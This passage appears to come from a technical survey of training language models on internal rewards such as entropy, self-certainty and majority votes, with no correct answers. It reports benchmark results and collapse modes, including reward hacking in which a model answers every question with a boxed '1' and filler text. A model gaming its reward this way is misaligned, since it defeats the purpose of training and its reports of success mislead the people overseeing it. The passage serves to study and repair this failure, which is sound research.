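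This calculation favours the most probable complete output, word for word, which may not contain the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose a model reaches answer A 60% of the time, in ten different wordings with a probability of 0.06 each, and answer B 40% of the time, always in the same words. Cubing these probabilities raises B's share to about 97%, because B's probability is not split among several wordings. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead groups outputs by meaning and lowers the entropy over the groups, though it warns that a model can still overfit to a confident wrong answer.

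When the current policy scores its own outputs, the objective is $(1-\beta)$ times the policy's expected log-probability under itself, plus $\beta$ times its expected log-probability under the reference model. For any $\beta$ below 1, the best policy puts all its probability on a single output. A policy that already does this, even with a bad output, cannot improve the objective by a small change. The KL penalty determines where sharpening stops if the scorer is frozen, but does not stop it if the scorer is online and $\beta$ is small. Agarwal and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.001 and note that the entropy reward dominates whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

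This calculation applies most directly to EM-RL-sequence. EM-RL subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each reward, so the size of the rewards still matters. GRPO, by contrast, divides by the standard deviation, which changes the balance between reward and penalty.

EM-RL's two rewards have the same expected value, since the average of $-\log \pi$ over a model's own samples is its entropy, but their updates differ. EM-RL-token, like GRPO with self-certainty, changes only how likely each text is. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) adds a direct entropy term, which also makes predictions more peaked on the same text. The log-probability reward doesn't need this term because its corresponding term averages to zero.

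### EM-RL: large gains on Qwen models

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts, and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the same model, on 25,000 programming prompts. Each update used 512 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct answers with GRPO and with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that uses the baseline just described. They also tested EM-FT, which minimises token entropy directly as a loss. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks, and two of the individual scores.

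| Training | Correct answers used in the reward or loss | MATH500 | Mathematics average | LiveCodeBench | Programming average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 43.8 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 73.0 | 43.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | no | 67.2 | 40.2 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | no | 67.2 | 41.6 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | no | 70.8 | 42.9 | 24.5 | 27.0 |

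EM-RL-token did slightly better on average than GRPO with correct answers and slightly worse than RLOO. EM-FT achieved most of the mathematics gain with one rollout per prompt and 40 updates, using less than a tenth of the compute. Such a gain from so little training suggests that the model already had much of the ability, and Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results the same way. They recommend entropy minimisation as a baseline, so that researchers can separate what a new training method contributes from what the starting model could already do.

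The EM-RL runs still relied on correct answers, because the trainers used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop each run. They stopped after about 100 updates for EM-RL, GRPO and RLOO. This accuracy was not part of the reward, but it determined which version of the model they kept. A trainer with no correct answers would lack that signal, which is very important when the reward can keep rising after accuracy has peaked. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, early stopping probably did more than the KL penalty to prevent excessive sharpening.

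The gains largely disappeared when the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. EM-RL-token raised its MATH500 score from 40.6% to 41.0%, while RLOO with correct answers raised it to 52.0%. On a benchmark of undergraduate science problems, both versions of EM-RL lowered accuracy by three to four points. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviors Qwen has before this training, which would make its confidence a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

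Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict a person's views on new questions from that person's other statements barely changed accuracy, which was 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% afterwards. The model's confidence may reflect common opinions in its training data rather than that person's views.

EM-INF lowers entropy without training the model. It adjusts the model's scores for the possible next tokens just before sampling, and stops once the entropy reaches a chosen floor, because going further would amount to always picking the most likely token. EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 40.5% to 42.0%. Because the weights never change, the model cannot drift towards more predictable text from one prompt to the next.

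EM-RL is still used as a standard method. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it with Intuitor in a software framework for reinforcement learning with few labels, where both supply rewards for questions without trusted answers.

### RENT: gains on the questions used for training

Prabhudesai and colleagues applied RENT to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using GRPO. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's questions, without the answers. For GSM8K they kept the training and test questions apart, but for the other benchmarks they tested each copy on the same questions it had trained on. Reusing the questions suits test-time adaptation, where the aim is to do well on those questions, but it gives little evidence about performance on new ones.

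To test whether RENT merely taught the models to put answers in the expected format, they also trained a control with a reward of 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. Other comparisons used random rewards, Intuitor's self-certainty, and a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains doctoral-level science questions.

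| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| majority answer | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

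RENT raised scores by 7.5 points on average, and a random reward achieved about a third of that gain. The rest is evidence that the entropy reward carries information beyond formatting. Its lead over the other confidence rewards is less certain, because it comes mainly from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The 9.8-point gap over the majority reward on AIME amounts to about three problems. Without AIME, the two methods have almost the same average.

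The GSM8K results are weaker. Mistral-7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2% on the separate test questions, but none of the other five models gained more than 1.1 points. For three of those five, the format reward did slightly better than RENT. Most of the five started above 85% and had little room to improve, so this is not strong evidence against RENT either.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence correlates with accuracy most strongly for the last few tokens of a response, especially those of the final answer, and only weakly for early ones. An average over a long response gives these few informative tokens very little weight.

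### What the claimed equivalence covers

*No Free Lunch* tries to explain these methods together, arguing that rewards for low token entropy, high average log-probability and self-certainty are "partially equivalent" because they all lower the policy's entropy. For token entropy, this follows almost from the definition, since the expected reward is the negative of the policy's entropy. The proofs for the other two rewards assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every output, so that changing one answer's parameter doesn't affect responses to other prompts, whereas real networks share parameters across prompts.

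The proof for self-certainty also assumes that training follows the gradient of the score directly, as with the direct loss that led to collapse in the Intuitor experiments, not GRPO. The proof for average log-probability requires the reward to correlate positively with the log-probability of the whole output. This condition can fail when outputs differ in length, as in the example of the 2-token and 20-token outputs, where entropy rises at first.

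In the experiments, the policy's entropy fell steadily under all three rewards. The rewards are still not interchangeable, because they can rank the same outputs differently and they led to very different accuracy.

### Early gains and later decline

The *No Free Lunch* experiments used the same training problems and number of problems per update as Intuitor's main runs, with eight rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.005. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500 after 20 and 80 updates.

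| Model | Start | Entropy, 20 | Entropy, 80 | Log-probability, 20 | Log-probability, 80 | Self-certainty, 20 | Self-certainty, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 72.0 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 72.2 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
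| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 61.9 | collapsed | 57.9 | collapsed | 62.1 | 49.6 |

The paper summarises the pattern as improvement over roughly the first 20 updates, followed by a decline to below the starting level. Self-certainty fits this description best, although the mathematics model kept improving and Qwen3-4B declined on MATH500 from the start. Token entropy fits it less well, since both Qwen3 models were still far above their starting scores on MATH500 after 80 updates. However, the same Qwen3-4B run rose from 50.0% to 61.5% on the harder 2025 AIME problems and then fell to 30.8%, a loss that was not visible in its MATH500 score.

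In the collapsed runs, gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly became much shorter. All three rewards were averages, which do not directly favour short answers, but a short answer can still score highly if its few tokens are very predictable. The reward formula therefore makes some shortcuts more likely without fully determining which one a policy learns.

The early gain came from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 updates with self-certainty, it gave 289 right answers, all but one in the right format, so its measured score rose even though it solved no more problems. After 40 updates, the detailed counts add up to 261 right answers. The paper gives this total as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Reasoning therefore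 did decline, but by less than the paper states.

### Why instruction-tuned models gained less

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B got worse on MATH500 under every reward. *No Free Lunch* attributes this to the model's lower initial entropy, which leaves less room for useful sharpening. The paper tested this by averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and training each mixture on self-certainty. The base model's entropy was 0.81 and the instruction-tuned model's was 0.38. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model started at an entropy of 0.49 or more and improved considerably. A mixture with 20% started at 0.44 and hardly improved.

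This supports a link between entropy and gains, but mixing weights changes more than entropy. A model with more instruction tuning probably also follows the answer format better, and format accounted for Qwen2.5-3B's early gain. Low entropy may therefore be a sign that a model already knows what it would learn from training on these rewards.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that the order of training had a similar effect. Over 16 random seeds, entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily lowered the average score on four mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation raised it. RENT's gains with instruction-tuned models seem to conflict with this pattern. The difference may come from training on the test questions, since the gains on the separate GSM8K questions were mostly small.

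### Less hesitation, then too little

*No Free Lunch* explains the rise and fall through words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "maybe", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Models tend to have high entropy at these points, so confidence rewards make these words rarer. Under self-certainty, their share of the words in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates.

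One of the paper's examples is a problem about finding the remainder when a polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, $-13x+3$, but kept revisiting the sign and the format until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80, it made an arithmetic slip while adding the $x$ terms and gave $-5x+3$ without checking. Training first reduced the rechecking enough for the model to finish, then removed the check that could have caught the error.

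The limit on response length contributes to this pattern. Responses on MATH500 were limited to 3,072 tokens, so a model could improve simply by stopping sooner, and a higher limit might have reduced the early improvement. The word counts don't fully explain the decline. For Qwen3-4B under self-certainty, the share of these words was 4.4% after both 20 and 80 updates, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2%. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy also declined, although the share of these words was only 0.7% even before training.

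The mathematics model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, kept most of its gains throughout. The paper suggests that strong knowledge of a subject lets a model reason well with less hesitation, but it does not test this by varying the model's knowledge separately. The explanation agrees with the sharpening calculation, in which a model benefits when its preferred outputs are usually right.

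## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

Entropy and likelihood rewards depend on the exact words of an output, so they can favour an answer just because the model always phrases it the same way. A majority-vote reward avoids this by comparing only final answers. The trainer samples several rollouts for a question, extracts the final answer from each, and rewards the rollouts that give the most common one. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can compare, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

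The vote is still a measurement of the model's own probabilities. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that end in that answer:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\ \text{answer}(y)=a} \pi(y \mid x).$$

The share of rollouts that end in $a$ estimates the model's total probability of answering $a$, which can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. If 40 of 64 rollouts give the same answer, the estimate is 0.625, with a standard error of about 0.06. Rewarding agreement therefore sharpens the model's distribution over answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that this training drives the probability of the model's top answer to 1, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong.

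### TTRL, step by step

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a benchmark's questions without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program takes the most common final answer as a provisional label. The trainer keeps 32 of the responses, gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and updates the model with GRPO. When the question comes up again, the program takes a new label from the updated model's responses, so the label can change. Smaller benchmarks got more passes, with 10 for MATH500 and 80 for the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

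Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. Of eight rollouts, five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. If each rollout that gives the majority answer, 12, receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from rewarding the correct answer.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Reward from the correct answer | Advantage from the correct answer |
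|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely. If seven of eight rollouts later answer 12, the one correct rollout receives an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer correct the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains vote share from round to round.

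Sampling more votes fixes only some of these errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide voting error into chance variation from sampling a limited number of rollouts and bias in the model's majority answer. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes is wrong about 27% of the time, and a majority of 65 only about 5%. If it picks the right one 40% of the time, a majority of 65 votes is wrong about 95% of the time. The trainer generally cannot detect this bias without outside information.

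### What TTRL achieved

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark and tested it on the same questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
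| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains are large and, unlike most of the gains from EM-RL, they extend to a Llama model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose almost as fast as when the trainers used the correct answers to the same questions. Copies trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so they had not simply memorised answers.

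Some of the improvement probably came from finishing answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, a difference that is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge. They also report failed runs on AIME 2024 with unsuitable sampling temperatures and batch sizes.

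### Why wrong labels can still help

When training began on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote produced the correct label for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the correct labels would have given. A wrong response still receives the proper reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit." In the group of eight above, only the rollout that answered 20 is a lucky hit. But if all eight answers are wrong and only two agree, six of the eight rewards are right. The model's answers on AIME 2024 were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up just 16.6% of predictions.

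The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks. The model solved about 13% of these problems before training, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the majority answer is wrong, only wrong responses get positive advantages. In the group of eight wrong answers where two agree, each of those two gets an advantage of 1.73.

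A more convincing explanation is that training on one question also improves the model's answers to others. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-vote majority on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which would be difficult if each label improved only the answer to its own question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this happens because all the questions share the model's parameters. Correct labels push the parameters in a common direction, while the pushes from wrong labels differ from question to question and largely cancel in a big batch.

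To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority labels and correct answers would produce from the same responses in five models. After they corrected for the noise from sampling questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. They estimated that the update for the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

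On this account, the effect of reward errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct rewards at random for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the expected update kept its direction. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, again 20% in total, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they flipped about 30% this way, the cosine was negative. On the same responses, the cosine was 0.997 for the majority vote and 0.90 for Intuitor's self-certainty reward, which was lower because self-certainty favours the same kind of response on every question.

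This evidence covers only the start of training, because Wilson and colleagues followed one model for 20 updates. Over those updates, the accuracy of the 64-vote majority answer on MATH500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on majority labels, and to 84.5% with training on correct answers. They expect majority labels to fail where the same error recurs across many questions.

### The drift towards one answer

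Zuo and colleagues wrote that majority voting mitigates reward hacking. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on the same reward for longer, with more questions, led to extreme reward hacking. They call their method Self-Rewarded Training, although the reward comes from votes, not written grades. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained using RLOO with 16 questions per update, 32 rollouts per question and a KL weight of 0.001.

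They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. After training on each, they measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's in all three cases. With MATH and the older AIME problems, the peak essentially matched training on correct answers. With DAPO, it was about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers.

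Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy in the run trained on correct answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began before the model had seen every question once. On MATH, the model collapsed in a similar way only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH.

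After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered every question with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. One response to a problem about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer. When the model collapsed, the reward jumped towards its maximum, the KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply, and accuracy on held-out problems fell. A trainer can observe the reward and the KL divergence without having the correct answers.

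The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so training made the answer predictable but not the text before and after it. That text had very high entropy, which an entropy reward would have penalised.

### Why a constant answer scores best

If the trainer samples many rollouts, the average reward for a question is close to the probability of the model's most common answer:

$$\text{average reward} \approx \max_a\, p(a \mid x).$$

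The reward has a maximum of 1, which a model reaches by always giving the same answer to a question. A model that reliably solves every problem therefore gets a perfect score, but so does a model that answers "1" to every problem. The KL penalty opposes large changes to the model, but at this weight it did not prevent the collapse.

The constant answer is easier to learn. Solving the problems in DAPO takes different reasoning for different questions, while always answering 1 earns full reward on all of them, including new ones. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, on difficult data, giving up pretrained knowledge and becoming consistent is easier for a model than learning the task.

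Such a habit can start on hard questions, where the vote is split. Suppose six of 32 rollouts answer 1. On an easy question where the other 26 give the correct answer, those six lose the vote and training makes them less likely. On a hard question where no other answer gets more than five votes, the same six win. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other 31 rollouts from each rollout's reward, so each winner gets an advantage of 1 − 5/31 = 0.84, compared with 0.19 for each correct rollout on the easy question. Training therefore reinforces each winning rollout more than four times as strongly on the hard question, even though the majority answer is much less reliable there.

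Correct answers are also more likely to lose on such questions. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from ordinary wrong votes cancel out. But if 1 wins on many hard questions in the same batch, the errors all push the model towards 1, and because the parameters are shared, it can start giving that answer to easier questions too. This mechanism is plausible but untested, because Shafayat and colleagues did not track which questions the constant answer won first.

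TTRL may have avoided the collapse partly because it trained on at most 500 questions at a time. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, and the updates faded before the model could settle on giving the same answer to every question.

### Stopping early, fixed labels and easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other test sets all peaked at nearly the same update, so it was close to its best at that point. Early stopping preserves the gain already made but cannot extend it, and it requires some correct answers.

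Another remedy uses labels from an earlier checkpoint. Before training, the starting model answered every DAPO question several times, and its majority answers served as labels for the entire run. Training was much more stable than with the online method, and accuracy was comparable. A constant answer no longer earns full reward, because the labels differ between questions and the policy cannot change them.

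The frozen model's different role may explain why this result seems to contradict the Intuitor experiments, in which the policy hacked a frozen scorer but not an online one. In those experiments, the frozen model scored any new text that the policy wrote. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the frozen model only supplied an answer key, so extra text could not improve a response's score unless it changed the final answer.

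When labels are fixed, the starting model's mistakes stay in them throughout training. Zuo and colleagues credit part of TTRL's success to labels that improve with the model. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes, but training on them gave far less of the update that correct answers would give. The accuracy curves in Shafayat and colleagues' comparison show little loss from fixing the labels, so the benefit of updating them may depend on the model and the length of training.

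The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected these questions either by how often the starting model solved them or by how large its majority was, which can be measured without correct answers. With either selection, the model did not collapse in three passes and was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable when trained on the same questions.

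Three passes through a third of the data take about as many updates as one pass through the whole set, so a shorter run alone does not explain the result. But the reward quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9, which left little for the model to learn from. The authors think this is probably why it did not learn to hack, but say that training could still collapse if it ran longer. Selecting easy questions also leaves out the problems whose correct answers are hardest to obtain, which are a main reason for using internal rewards.

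### Adding confidence and a score for the reasoning

A vote counts every rollout equally and ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. In October 2025, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, proposed COMPASS, which changes both. At each token, it measures the gap $d_t$ between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. A rollout's vote has the weight

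$$c(y) = \exp\big(-\text{std}_t(d_t)\big),$$

so rollouts with a steadier gap count for more. The answer with the largest total weight becomes the label. In one of the paper's examples, a correct and an incorrect answer have three votes each, and the weights break the tie in favour of the correct one, by 2.455 to 2.414.

The weights can change which answer wins only when the vote is close. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so every weight lies between about 0.61 and 1. In the group where five rollouts answered 12 and two answered 15, the wrong answer would have a total weight of at least 3.03 and the correct one at most 2. A steady gap also doesn't always mean high confidence, because a rollout with the same small gap at every token gets the maximum weight.

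COMPASS multiplies the reward for matching the label by a credibility score, which is the highest weight among the rollouts that match it divided by the highest weight in the whole group. If this were the only reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the factor. It matters because COMPASS also adds a reward for the reasoning path:

$$R_{\text{path}}(y) = \sum_t w_t\, d_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{H_t}}{\sum_s e^{H_s}}.$$

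This formula rewards decisive predictions and gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy $H_t$, where the model is choosing between several plausible continuations. These tokens can still have little influence in a long response. If 20 tokens have an entropy of 2 and the other 980 have an entropy near 0, the 20 carry only about 13% of the total weight. A model could then raise its score by adding predictable text, as with other averages over tokens.

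COMPASS usually did slightly better than TTRL on the same benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 compared with TTRL's 15.8%, a difference of less than one problem, and 29.3% on GPQA compared with 26.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it led by 3.5 points on AIME 2024 and 3.0 on AMC after both methods had trained for about a fifth of TTRL's usual schedule. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it did worse on AIME 2024, scoring 3.5% compared with 6.7%. Xing and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in such a weak model reflects confusion, so rewarding decisiveness can reinforce mistakes.

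During training on AIME 2024, COMPASS produced more accurate labels than TTRL, and its most common answer took a smaller share of the votes. This suggests that COMPASS converges more slowly on one answer, but Xing and colleagues did not test it for reward hacking or run long training on a large set of questions, as in the DAPO run that collapsed. The path reward would probably discourage incoherent text around a boxed 1, since in one of their examples an incoherent solution scored 0.093 and a clear one 0.849. But a model that gave the same answer to every question in fluent, predictable sentences would still receive the full answer reward and a high path reward.

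## Repairs for language models: combined rewards, an added scorer and peer models

The COMPASS experiments were too short to show whether rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer prevents collapse. Researchers have since tested three repairs in longer runs. One combines two internal rewards, one adds a separate model that checks the reasoning, and one has different models label each other's answers.

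### Combining votes with self-certainty

*Two is better than one* adds a reward for agreement to Intuitor's self-certainty, because self-certainty doesn't measure whether the text contains an answer. It keeps self-certainty because a vote counts only the answers, not the text around them.

The agreement reward is the share of readable answers in the group that match the rollout's own. If five of seven rollouts answer 12, one answers 15 and one gives no readable answer, the five each get 5/6, the one that answers 15 gets 1/6, and the unreadable one gets 0. Each rollout also earns a 0.1 bonus for putting its answer in a box.

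These rewards lie roughly between 0 and 1, but self-certainty scores can differ by several points within a group. In the next table, rollouts A, B and C give the same answer, and D gives a different one very confidently.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Self-certainty | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Advantage from the sum of both | −1.12 | −0.52 | 0.07 | 1.57 |
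| Agreement, normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Self-certainty, normalised | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Average of the normalised rewards | −0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.06 |

If the trainer adds the raw rewards and then normalises the total, D gets by far the highest advantage and the vote has almost no effect. This happens because the self-certainty scores are so spread out. Subtracting 20 from all of them would not change the advantages. If the trainer instead normalises each reward within the group before averaging, both rewards count equally, and C, the most confident of the rollouts that agree, gets the highest advantage.

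Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced this separate normalisation in *GDPO* (2026) for models trained on several rewards at once, and called it Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. They show that GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. For example, suppose a group has two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the rewards are summed before normalisation, the better rollout gets an advantage of 1 whether it beats the other on both rewards or beats it on one and ties on the other. If each reward is normalised separately and the results are added, its total is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

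*Two is better than one* compared separate normalisation of the self-certainty and agreement rewards with their raw sum on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With separate normalisation, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% after 280 updates. With the raw sum, it peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Under the raw sum, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from agreement.

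### A penalty on a few tokens

The framework's other component, KL-Cov, tries to stop the model's predictions from becoming too peaked. In each batch, it gives every token $y_i$ the score

$$\big(\log \pi(y_i) - \text{average log-probability}\big)\times\big(A_i - \text{average advantage}\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of the rollout that contains the token. The score is high for a likely token in a successful rollout, which training makes more likely still. It is also high for an unlikely token in an unsuccessful rollout, which training makes even rarer. Both changes sharpen the model's predictions.

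For the 2% of tokens with the highest scores, KL-Cov replaces clipping with a penalty of $\beta_{\text{cov}}\,|\log \rho_i|$, where $\rho_i$ is GRPO's probability ratio for token $i$. The other 98% follow the usual GRPO update.

KL-Cov probably selects mostly unlikely tokens. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. A token with a probability of 0.99 in a rollout with an advantage of 1.5 scores about 0.4, and no token in that rollout can score above 0.45, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. A token with a probability of 0.05 in a rollout with an advantage of −1.5 scores about 4.0. KL-Cov may therefore work mainly by protecting rare words, including words like "wait" that confidence rewards tend to remove.

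### Results over 340 updates

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH for 340 updates, nearly six passes through the data. Like Intuitor, they used seven rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.005, but Intuitor's main runs ended after 58 updates. The table gives the 1.5B model's best and final accuracy in percent. The run with agreement alone ended after 280 updates.

| Reward | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, final | MATH500, best | MATH500, final |
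|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct answers | 74.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 1.4 |
| self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| both | 73.2 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| both, with KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

The four runs without correct answers have similar best scores, so the repair affects how long the gain lasts much more than how large it is.

When agreement was the only reward, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between updates 120 and 140. Responses grew longer and less predictable while their final answers converged on a single answer, similar to the constant-answer collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found. When self-certainty was the only reward, the model learned a short template in which it announced a plan, repeated the first step and never gave an answer.

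Combining the rewards delayed the collapse. GSM8K accuracy was 56.6% after 240 updates but only 1.1% after 260, when the model had begun writing short templates. Adding KL-Cov prevented the collapse for the rest of the run, although GSM8K accuracy fell by about eight points from its peak. A run with self-certainty and KL-Cov but no agreement reward still collapsed after about 200 updates.

Without KL-Cov, the 3B model lasted longer and finished with 80.4% on GSM8K, but its MATH500 accuracy fell from 64.6% to 47.4%. With KL-Cov, it finished at 62.2% on MATH500, close to the 65.2% from training on correct answers.

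After 240 updates with the combined method, the 7B model scored 91.5% on GSM8K and 73.4% on MATH500, compared with 91.7% and 74.2% when the reward was based on correct answers. Intuitor's accuracy was zero from update 100. But all these runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Zhao and colleagues had already found too high for Intuitor with a 7B model. The combined method works at this rate, but Intuitor would probably have lasted longer at a lower one. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Intuitor's accuracy declined over 200 updates without collapsing completely, while the combined method kept at least 95% of its peak accuracy on both benchmarks.

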